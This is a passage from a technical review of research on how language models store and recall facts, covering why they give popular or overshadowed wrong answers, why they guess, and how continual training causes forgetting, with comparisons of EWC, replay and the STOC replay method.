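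The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model's answer was right, using ten sets of questions with more than 40,000 questions in total. The classifier's only input was the attention weights from the end of the prompt to the subject or to other words that constrain the answer. It predicted correctness about as well as the model's own confidence did, and combining the two usually worked best. In some cases the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence and almost no attention to the subject, as would be expected if the answer came from the relation alone.

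In other cases, the model attended to the subject and still answered incorrectly. A weak or misleading support vector would cause this, and changing where the model attends would not correct it.

*Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty, 2024) reported a seemingly opposite result for the same family of models. It compared 50 very popular questions with 50 unpopular ones and found that key words in the popular questions received less attention. If popular subjects get less attention but better answers, low attention can't be a general sign of error.

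But the two studies measured different things. Bajpai and colleagues averaged attention over all heads, included attention to the relation words as well as the subject words, and defined a question's popularity as the average popularity of its subject and answer. The classifier of Yuksekgonul and colleagues could give each head its own weight, including a negative one, so it could use signals from heads that recall facts even if average attention fell. The results are compatible if a few heads attend more to popular subjects and most attend less. Measuring each head's attention to subject and relation words separately would show whether this is the case.

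### Popular wrong answers

If a model falls back on frequencies, its wrong answers should be popular ones. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. The researchers estimated each answer's popularity from Wikipedia pages in different languages, and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question.

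They report that 40% to 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the right one, and that 20% to 40% occurred with the subject more often than the right one did. About half of all wrong answers would be more popular even if popularity played no role, which makes the 40% to 70% range less striking. The medians for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) differ clearly among the three topics.

| ChatGPT's wrong answers | Directors | Performers | Birthplaces |
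|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Popularity of the model's answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Articles with the subject and the right answer | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Articles with the subject and the model's answer | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Distinct answers as a share of wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |

Only the birthplaces fit the prediction well. The model named much better-known cities than the right ones and often repeated them. This is close to relation-only behaviour, although a model that completely ignored the player would name the same city every time. For films, the typical wrong director was less well known than the right one. The model may have confused the film with another one, or named someone else who worked on the right film. Ni and colleagues give the example of naming a film's producer instead of its director, which fits the subject but not the question.

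A token-by-token table easily explains the producer error. The film's title supports both the director and the producer because both names occur near it, so the choice between them depends on the word "directed". If the producer's name occurs more often with the title, weak support from "directed" may not be enough to make the director the answer.

When the models gave wrong answers about songs, they were also more confident if more articles mentioned both the song and the answer. After controlling for the popularity of each, the correlation was 0.66 for ChatGPT and 0.46 for Llama-3-8B. In Qwen2.5 models it was 0.22 at 7 billion parameters and 0.24 at 32 billion, so larger size didn't remove the effect. For birthplaces it was close to zero or slightly negative, probably because players and their home towns rarely appear together. These models are much older and mostly much smaller than the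 strongest ones of 2026, so their error rates don't apply to those newer models, though the pattern may.

### When common facts overshadow rare ones

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied competition between facts more directly. In one example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, a politician. Here "North Korea" has overshadowed "singer", so the answer fits the place but not the occupation. Overshadowing can therefore affect any part of a prompt.

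They built pairs of fact sets from random tokens. All the prompts in a pair share some words, and each also has words of its own. Prompts in the larger set lead to answer A, and those in the smaller set lead to answer B. They measured how often a model wrongly gave answer A to prompts from the smaller set, then divided that rate by the rate at which the model recalled A correctly.

They trained models from scratch and varied one factor at a time:

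- the larger set had between 2 and 100 times as many examples as the smaller one,
- the whole prompt was between 1 and 100 times as long as its distinctive part, and
- the models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters.

The relative error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of each factor. This relationship fit the tested range well, but it can't continue indefinitely because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

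Frequency storage can explain the first result. If the larger set has P times as many examples, the shared words favour answer A by ln P in the reference state, which is 0.7 for P = 2 and 4.6 for P = 100. The distinctive words have to outweigh this, but they occur too rarely to build up much support quickly. With enough training, a token that occurs only with B would always win, so the theory predicts these errors only while facts are partly learned. Zhang and colleagues trained their models until the loss stopped improving, which suggests that other causes contribute.

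The effect of length also makes sense if tokens compete for attention. At the start of training, when attention is still even, "singer" gets a seventh of the total in the seven-word prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is". One distinctive token in a prompt of 100 tokens gets 1%.

The theory of Wang and colleagues doesn't include model size, so frequency storage can't explain the third result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more and therefore merge rare facts into common ones. Larger Llama-2 models did better on less popular players, which seems to conflict with this explanation. But those models differ in what they learned from ordinary text, whereas here all models saw the same small artificial datasets. A larger model may store more rare facts overall and still be more prone to this confusion.

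The overshadowed fact is often still in the model. Zhang and colleagues removed certain words from a prompt, compared the predictions with and without them, and amplified the difference. If "singer" makes even a small difference to the prediction, amplifying that difference can be enough to change the answer. Without further training, this method improved accuracy by 27.9% on their own test of overshadowing, and by 13.1% and 18.3% on two existing tests in which a familiar answer competes with the right one.

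### Why a model answers at all

Frequencies can explain why a model says "Madrid" rather than "banana", but not why it names a city instead of saying "I don't know". In the invented biographies, every sentence about a university ends with its name, so the models train on no examples of not knowing. A model that people use could learn to decline to answer, depending on how developers train and test it.

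Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace errors in pre-training to a classification problem: if nothing in the data distinguishes a true statement from a plausible false one, a model will sometimes produce the false one. They argue that these errors then persist because most tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty.

*Innovation* (2026) gives a lower bound on the rate of errors a model makes when it produces statements that weren't in its training data. The bound is proportional to how often the model produces such statements. A larger training corpus doesn't remove the bound if the model still produces new statements. For these statements, the model may have no stored frequency for the right answer. The frequencies of other answers then determine which wrong answer it gives, but the error occurs because the model answers without the necessary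 information.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains the incentive to guess. Under the usual right-or-wrong marking, "I don't know" scores zero, while any guess that might be right has a positive expected score. A relation-only model with eight equally likely answers would average 0.125 points per question by guessing. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.75, and a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the marking of the tests that developers already compete on, because adding a few new hallucination tests would leave the old incentive in place.

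Such a penalty would discourage relation-only guesses, whose probabilities are low. It would do less to prevent popular or overshadowing answers, because models are often confident in them. Ni and colleagues tested six models and found that their average confidence in a wrong answer was 0.765, well above the 50% threshold. When Ni and colleagues recalculated confidence using the popularity of the subject and the answer and how often the two occur together, the average fell to 0.254. A model that used this corrected figure would decline many of the questions it now gets wrong.

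## Losing old facts while learning new ones

A model can also lose facts it once recalled reliably. This often happens in continual pre-training, when developers train a finished model on new text with the same next-token objective. If a model stores facts as frequencies in the columns of individual tokens, new text containing those tokens will overwrite the stored facts.

### One first name in two sets of people

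Suppose there are only two universities, Kentucky and Arizona, equally common in both the old and the new text. In the old text, 80% of the people called Sam went to Kentucky, while in the new text, 80% of a different set of Sams went to Arizona. In the reference state, "Sam" first supports Kentucky over Arizona by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. After enough training on the new text alone, it supports Arizona over Kentucky by the same amount.

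Suppose also that "Mowdy" supports Kentucky by 1 and that nobody in the new text has this surname. The probability of Kentucky for Sam Mowdy then falls from 92% to 40%, even though the column for "Mowdy" has not changed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the new text alone determines the model's final predictions, so the model forgets the old facts completely. Their first theorem does not support this for every token, because a column changes only when its token appears. Weight decay would also shrink unused columns, but only by about 2% with their training settings. How much the model forgets therefore depends on how many old names recur in the new text. If they drew surnames from a list of 1,000, as in the dataset they adapted, about 20 of their 20,000 new people would share each surname, and almost every column would change.

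### Accuracy after 20,000 new people

To measure forgetting, Wang and colleagues took the models they had trained on five biographies per person and trained them further on 20,000 new people.

| Model | Old people, before | Old people, after | New people, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, first token | 94.7% | 9.1% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, first token | 95.1% | 25.2% | 95.4% |
| Pythia-160M, whole answer | 81.3% | 1.2% | 68.5% |
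| Qwen2.5-0.5B, whole answer | 83.4% | 5.1% | 65.2% |

On the old people, Pythia did no better than always guessing the most common first token (about 11%), but Qwen retained some information about them. The runs stopped early, once the models had learned the first tokens of most new answers, so the scores do not measure the end point that the theory describes.

The pre-trained models learned facts about the new people faster than untrained models did. The equations for support and attention predict this, because pre-training has already raised the attention weights. Zucchet and colleagues also found that new groups of people became easier to learn as training went on, which they attribute to better attention patterns.

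### Damage to the feed-forward memories

Zucchet and colleagues took a model that had learned facts about 64,000 people and trained it on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within roughly a hundred steps, when it had still learned very little about the new ones. Training on more new people made the collapse worse, although the model kept some accuracy on the original ones.

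Attention patterns stayed stable throughout, so the model was still attending to the names. To test whether stored associations could be the cause of the collapse, the team trained a small feed-forward network with no attention layers. It learned to map 8,192 random vectors, standing for names, to 30 possible answers. Training it on new pairs then reproduced the main features of the collapse.

Further training on people the model had already seen did not cause the rapid drop in accuracy that training on new people did. In one experiment, a model knew roughly half the facts about 120,000 rarely mentioned people, and extra training on them raised its accuracy to nearly 70%.

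Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found similar evidence in a model pre-trained on ordinary text. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not, updating different parts of the network, and tested it on other facts it could recall before this training.

| Parts updated | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
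|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, but without new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Changing only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as changing everything. The attention-only result is harder to interpret, because that model barely learned any new facts that could interfere with the old ones.

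### Similar names cause more forgetting

The example with "Sam" implies that new names do more harm when they share tokens with old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. With a million new facts, the recombined names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points. The random identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale.

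They then replaced one or two tokens in each name-like string with pieces of identifiers. Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal vectors for the invented places and those for real cities, measured before the new training.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
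| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Every condition used the same question and the same set of answers. Changes to the columns of the question words can therefore explain little more than the 2.1 points that the identifiers caused, and most of the forgetting depended on the names.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory in which learning one fact changes the scores for another in proportion to the overlap between the two subjects' vectors. The one-layer model of Wang and colleagues is a special case. In that model, one step on a new sentence changes the score of answer o in an old prompt by

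η_Y × (push on o) × (sum of z_s² over the tokens that both prompts contain).

The two accounts differ for similar names that share no tokens. In an example from Kaplan and colleagues, a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece and then gets Milan's location wrong. A table with one column per token could produce this error only through the words of the question, whereas overlapping vectors can produce it directly. Measuring forgetting separately for old names that share no token with any new name would show which account is more accurate.

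### Old facts that come back

Zucchet and colleagues noticed that accuracy on people learned earlier sometimes recovered slightly without further training on them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, made this recovery much larger in an experiment. They split the possible answers to each question in half, giving old group A answers from the first half and old group B answers from the second. After learning both groups, the model trained only on new people with answers from the second half.

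Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, although no text about group A appeared, and then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly from the start.

Frequency storage can explain the collapse. A word such as "hometown" now occurs only with cities from the second half, so its column raises those cities' scores for every person. Palit and colleagues found such a shift, which affected all old facts about an attribute equally. When they subtracted it from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

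The recovery requires transformers to rescale each internal vector to a standard length, a step that the one-layer theory leaves out. Because the length is fixed, a large shared component leaves less room for information about the individual. Once the model has learned the new individuals, the shared component interferes with predicting their answers, and training reduces it again. In a minimal model without rescaling, group A never recovered.

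The same team trained OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on two kinds of new facts. Recall of old facts fell and then recovered when the model was trained on invented people with randomly assigned answers, but kept falling when it was trained on real products and their manufacturers. The researchers suggest that the shared component stays useful in the second case because a product's type helps predict its manufacturer. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored many of the old facts, while removing a random direction did not.

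These results show that a model can retain some facts it can no longer produce, but not how much of the forgetting in Wang and colleagues' experiment was reversible. In that experiment, old and new people had the same possible answers, a condition under which Palit and colleagues saw a slow, lasting decline. But Zucchet and colleagues saw a rapid collapse and describe no split between old and new answers, so concentrated answers can't be the only cause of rapid collapse. Subtracting the shared shift from Wang and colleagues' models would show how many old facts the models still contain.

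*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also interprets forgetting as lost access, but acknowledges that its evidence is indirect. The paper relies on the probability that the model still gives to one statement of each fact, and it doesn't recover the forgotten answers.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to prevent forgetting by making important weights harder to change. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new text:

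(k/2) × Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i*)².

Here θ_i* is a weight's value before the new training, ω_i is its importance and k sets the strength of the penalty. EWC estimates importance from the Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the right answer on old data.

Wang and colleagues argue that EWC slows forgetting without changing where training ends. According to their analysis, a token's old knowledge survives only if every entry in its column is important, and some entries always matter little because a model stores so much knowledge in a limited number of weights.

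But the smallest importance in a column limits only the protection of the least important entry. Consider a single entry y that the new data pull towards u_new with strength h, while the penalty pulls it towards u_old with strength kω. Training ends at

y = (h × u_new + kω × u_old) / (h + kω).

If the two strengths are equal, the entry ends halfway between the old and new values. If the penalty is nine times as strong, the entry ends 90% of the way from the new value to the old one. The penalty leaves the end point unchanged only for entries with zero importance. Wang and colleagues write that adjusting k trades old knowledge against new, which is hard to reconcile with an unchanged end point.

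*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) gives a better reason to expect EWC to fail. In a classifier's last layer, the importance EWC assigns to the weights for the right answer is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives that answer. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.99, so EWC gives the least protection to the answers the model knows best.

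For a wrong answer, the factor is p², which is also close to zero in a confident model. EWC therefore does little to stop new text from raising the support of "Sam" for Arizona above its support for Kentucky. This gives some backing to the claim that unimportant entries matter, because an entry that has no effect now can cause an error after a large change.

Liu and Chang reverse the sign of every score when they calculate importance, which gives the weights for the right answer high importance. They report large improvements over EWC in image classification and in training models on images and text. The change gives little protection to the weights for most wrong answers, so it might help less with facts that compete for shared tokens.

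In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, no penalty strength preserved the old facts.

| k | Pythia, old people | Qwen, old people | Pythia, whole answers for new people | Qwen, whole answers for new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 25.2% | 68.5% | 65.2% |
| 1 million | 9.0% | 23.2% | 39.5% | 39.7% |
| 10 million | 9.1% | 12.6% | 9.7% | 18.6% |
| 100 million | 8.7% | 13.2% | 11.8% | 10.0% |

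The first two columns of results show first-token accuracy, which was at least 92.7% on new people in every run. So the penalty slowed forgetting early on but did not help once the models had learned the new first tokens. It also made the models much worse at completing the new answers.

None of these penalties was strong enough to stop the models from learning. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, tested penalty strengths up to a trillion while training a 2-billion-parameter model on Lithuanian text. Above about 100 billion, the penalty nearly stopped the model from learning. The model's scores on English tests dropped without EWC, but with it the model kept its English abilities on all seven tests and improved on five of the seven Lithuanian versions.

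The two sets of penalty strengths are not directly comparable, because the size of the Fisher information depends on the model and the data. The Lithuanian study also measured broad abilities rather than individual facts, and it estimated parameter importance from one of the tests it later used for evaluation. Still, it shows that EWC can change the outcome of training.

For facts, Kaplan and colleagues got results closer to those of Wang and colleagues. EWC and other ways of limiting weight changes left accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%, close to ordinary training. Penalising changes in the model's predictions, which they call self-distillation, kept accuracy at 91%, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. The weakness of the other methods therefore seems to come from limiting changes in weights rather than in predictions.

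### Mixing in old text

Replay adds old text to the new training data, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. Wang and colleagues explain its effect with a mixed answer distribution. If a share α of the data is new, a token's answers move towards

(1 − α) × old shares + α × new shares.

In the earlier example, 10% replay raises Kentucky's share among the Sams from 20% to 26% and the probability for Sam Mowdy from 40% to 49%. An even mix cancels the bias from "Sam" and raises the probability to 73%.

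This formula suggests that a little replay has only a small effect, but it assumes that the token is equally common in the old and new text. "Mowdy" occurs only in the old text, so all its answers still come from there, even with 10% replay. Each replayed sentence about Mowdy's university also increases the surname's support for Kentucky, which can offset the change in "Sam".

Two experiments with Qwen replayed the same number of biographies to test how much coverage matters. One replayed a single biography of every person in the old data, and the other replayed two biographies each for half of those people.

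| Share of old text | Every person covered | Half the people covered |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 95.1% | 82.6% |
| 20% | 94.9% | 82.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 82.8% |

The share of old text hardly affected first-token accuracy on old people, but the number of old people included in the replay did. With 10% replay covering half of them, if accuracy was about 94% on that half, it was about 71% on the other half, compared with 25.2% without any replay. Replaying facts about some people therefore protects many facts about others. Frequency storage can explain this through shared tokens, and the shared shift that Palit and colleagues describe would have the same effect.

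Wang and colleagues also argue that replay strengthens old knowledge by making the oscillations around the end point larger. This argument is less convincing, because random pushes that average to zero do not favour old answers over new ones.

In the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, replay reduced the final loss of old facts and helped restore them, but it did not prevent the sharp initial drop.

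Another limit, absent from the one-layer theory, is how much a model can store. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models with 6 million parameters mainly on English and then on Spanish. After initial training on 20 tokens per parameter, a model could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, even with a penalty that kept its predictions on old text stable.

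### Replay text from the old model

Developers often don't have the text a model was originally trained on. *Replay on Demand* (2026) substituted a public collection for Qwen3.5's undisclosed training data, but warned that results on substitute text may track forgetting less closely than results on the original text.

The old model can instead write its own replay text. LAMOL, a method from 2020, prompts it with special tokens. Wang and colleagues propose a method called STOC (Selecting Tokens via attentiOn Contribution), which takes its prompts from the new text:

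1. The model reads a new training example, and STOC averages the attention each token receives over all layers and heads.
2. A sliding window selects short snippets that receive the most attention.
3. The old model continues each snippet, which produces replay text.
4. A filter removes near-duplicates.

The reasoning is that tokens with few answers attract attention and carry specific knowledge, so prompting the old model with them should make it write down facts. The table shows Pythia's first-token accuracy on people it learned about earlier, for different prompts and shares of new text.

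| Source of the prompt | 50% new | 67% new | 80% new | 90% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random snippets | 19.0% | 18.3% | 16.6% | 11.0% |
| LAMOL | 21.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| STOC | 55.9% | 54.9% | 49.8% | 22.0% |

Accuracy on new people was about 94% in every case. STOC's advantage is large, but its best result is still far below the 94.7% Pythia scored before learning the new people. Freezing the first six layers raised STOC's accuracy to 59.1% with an even mix and 44.8% with 10% replay. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* had found that freezing lower layers reduces forgetting, though less than replaying real data does.

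On Qwen, STOC barely beat LAMOL. First-token accuracy was 68.5% for STOC and 67.2% for LAMOL with a third of the data replayed, and 64.7% and 62.6% with a tenth replayed. The gap was wider for whole answers (47.3% against 39.4% with a third replayed), but it nearly disappeared when both methods also froze the first 12 layers. Replaying real biographies of only half the people preserved much more, with a first-token accuracy of about 83%. There is no result for random snippets on Qwen, so the strongest comparison exists for only one small model.

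### Results on real text

Wang and colleagues also trained publicly released versions of both models on three sets of real facts. The table shows each method's accuracy on old knowledge with the better of two replay proportions.

| Model and new facts | No replay | LAMOL | STOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, ZSRE | 24.4% | 25.0% | 27.6% |
| Pythia, Wiki_Bio | 13.2% | 22.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia, Wiki_Recent | 18.1% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
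| Qwen, ZSRE | 34.6% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen, Wiki_Bio | 32.3% | 34.7% | 35.6% |
| Qwen, Wiki_Recent | 19.3% | 20.5% | 21.4% |

STOC usually did best, but its lead was mostly a few points or less. On ZSRE, it tied with LAMOL on Qwen but preserved more of the new knowledge (62.6% against 58.4%).

In a larger test, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were trained on a billion tokens of legal text and then answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

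| Model and questions | No replay | LAMOL | STOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, subjects other than law | 22.5% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| 0.6B, law | 24.4% | 29.4% | 30.9% |
| 1.7B, subjects other than law | 23.6% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| 1.7B, law | 24.0% | 28.9% | 32.0% |

Without replay, the models scored no better than guessing (25% on four-option questions), even on law, the subject they had just studied. They may therefore have lost the ability to answer such questions rather than the knowledge itself. Each kind of replay prevented much of this loss, and STOC added only 1.3 to 3.2 points to LAMOL's scores.

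### Useful prompts or a test of attention

STOC's success shows that snippets that receive a lot of attention can make useful prompts. But STOC never measures answer diversity, so its success doesn't show that attention follows diversity.

STOC may outperform LAMOL partly because its samples are more varied. Removing duplicates left very few of LAMOL's samples but nearly all of STOC's. Both methods used the same number of replay tokens, but the experiment with half the people from the old data shows that coverage matters as well as the number of tokens.

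Random snippets are a better control because they also come from varied text. But many templates have more than 40 tokens, so a short random snippet will often contain no name. The old model then has to continue a fragment, such as "bottles of 1988 Bordeaux", that doesn't identify the person. STOC could do better simply by selecting names, which could attract attention because they are rare or come first in each biography.

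Selecting names creates another problem, because the snippets come from biographies of new people, and the old model was not trained on any facts about them. If it continues a new person's name, the facts it generates will be made up. This text could still preserve the old answer distributions of shared tokens such as "Sam", as Wang and colleagues intend, but it would also contradict the new biographies. Counting how many replayed names and facts match the old data would show whether STOC retrieves old knowledge or mainly reproduces its statistics.

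Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting without choosing any prompts. They sampled text from the old model, given only a start-of-text marker, then penalised changes in the new model's predictions on those samples. This worked about as well as replaying real text in a 205-million-parameter model trained on mathematics. It also worked in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained to write chip-design code. They measured prediction loss and general test scores rather than recall of facts about particular people, so their method might still lose rare facts that STOC would preserve.

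A direct test would compare replay text generated from four kinds of snippet, keeping the amount and variety of text equal: snippets with the most attention, those with the rarest tokens, those whose tokens have the least diverse answers, and the opening words of each biography. If the opening words worked as well as STOC, the diversity theory would not be needed to explain STOC's success. If snippets with less diverse answers worked best among those with equally rare tokens, diversity would be useful for choosing what to replay, whether or not it determines attention.
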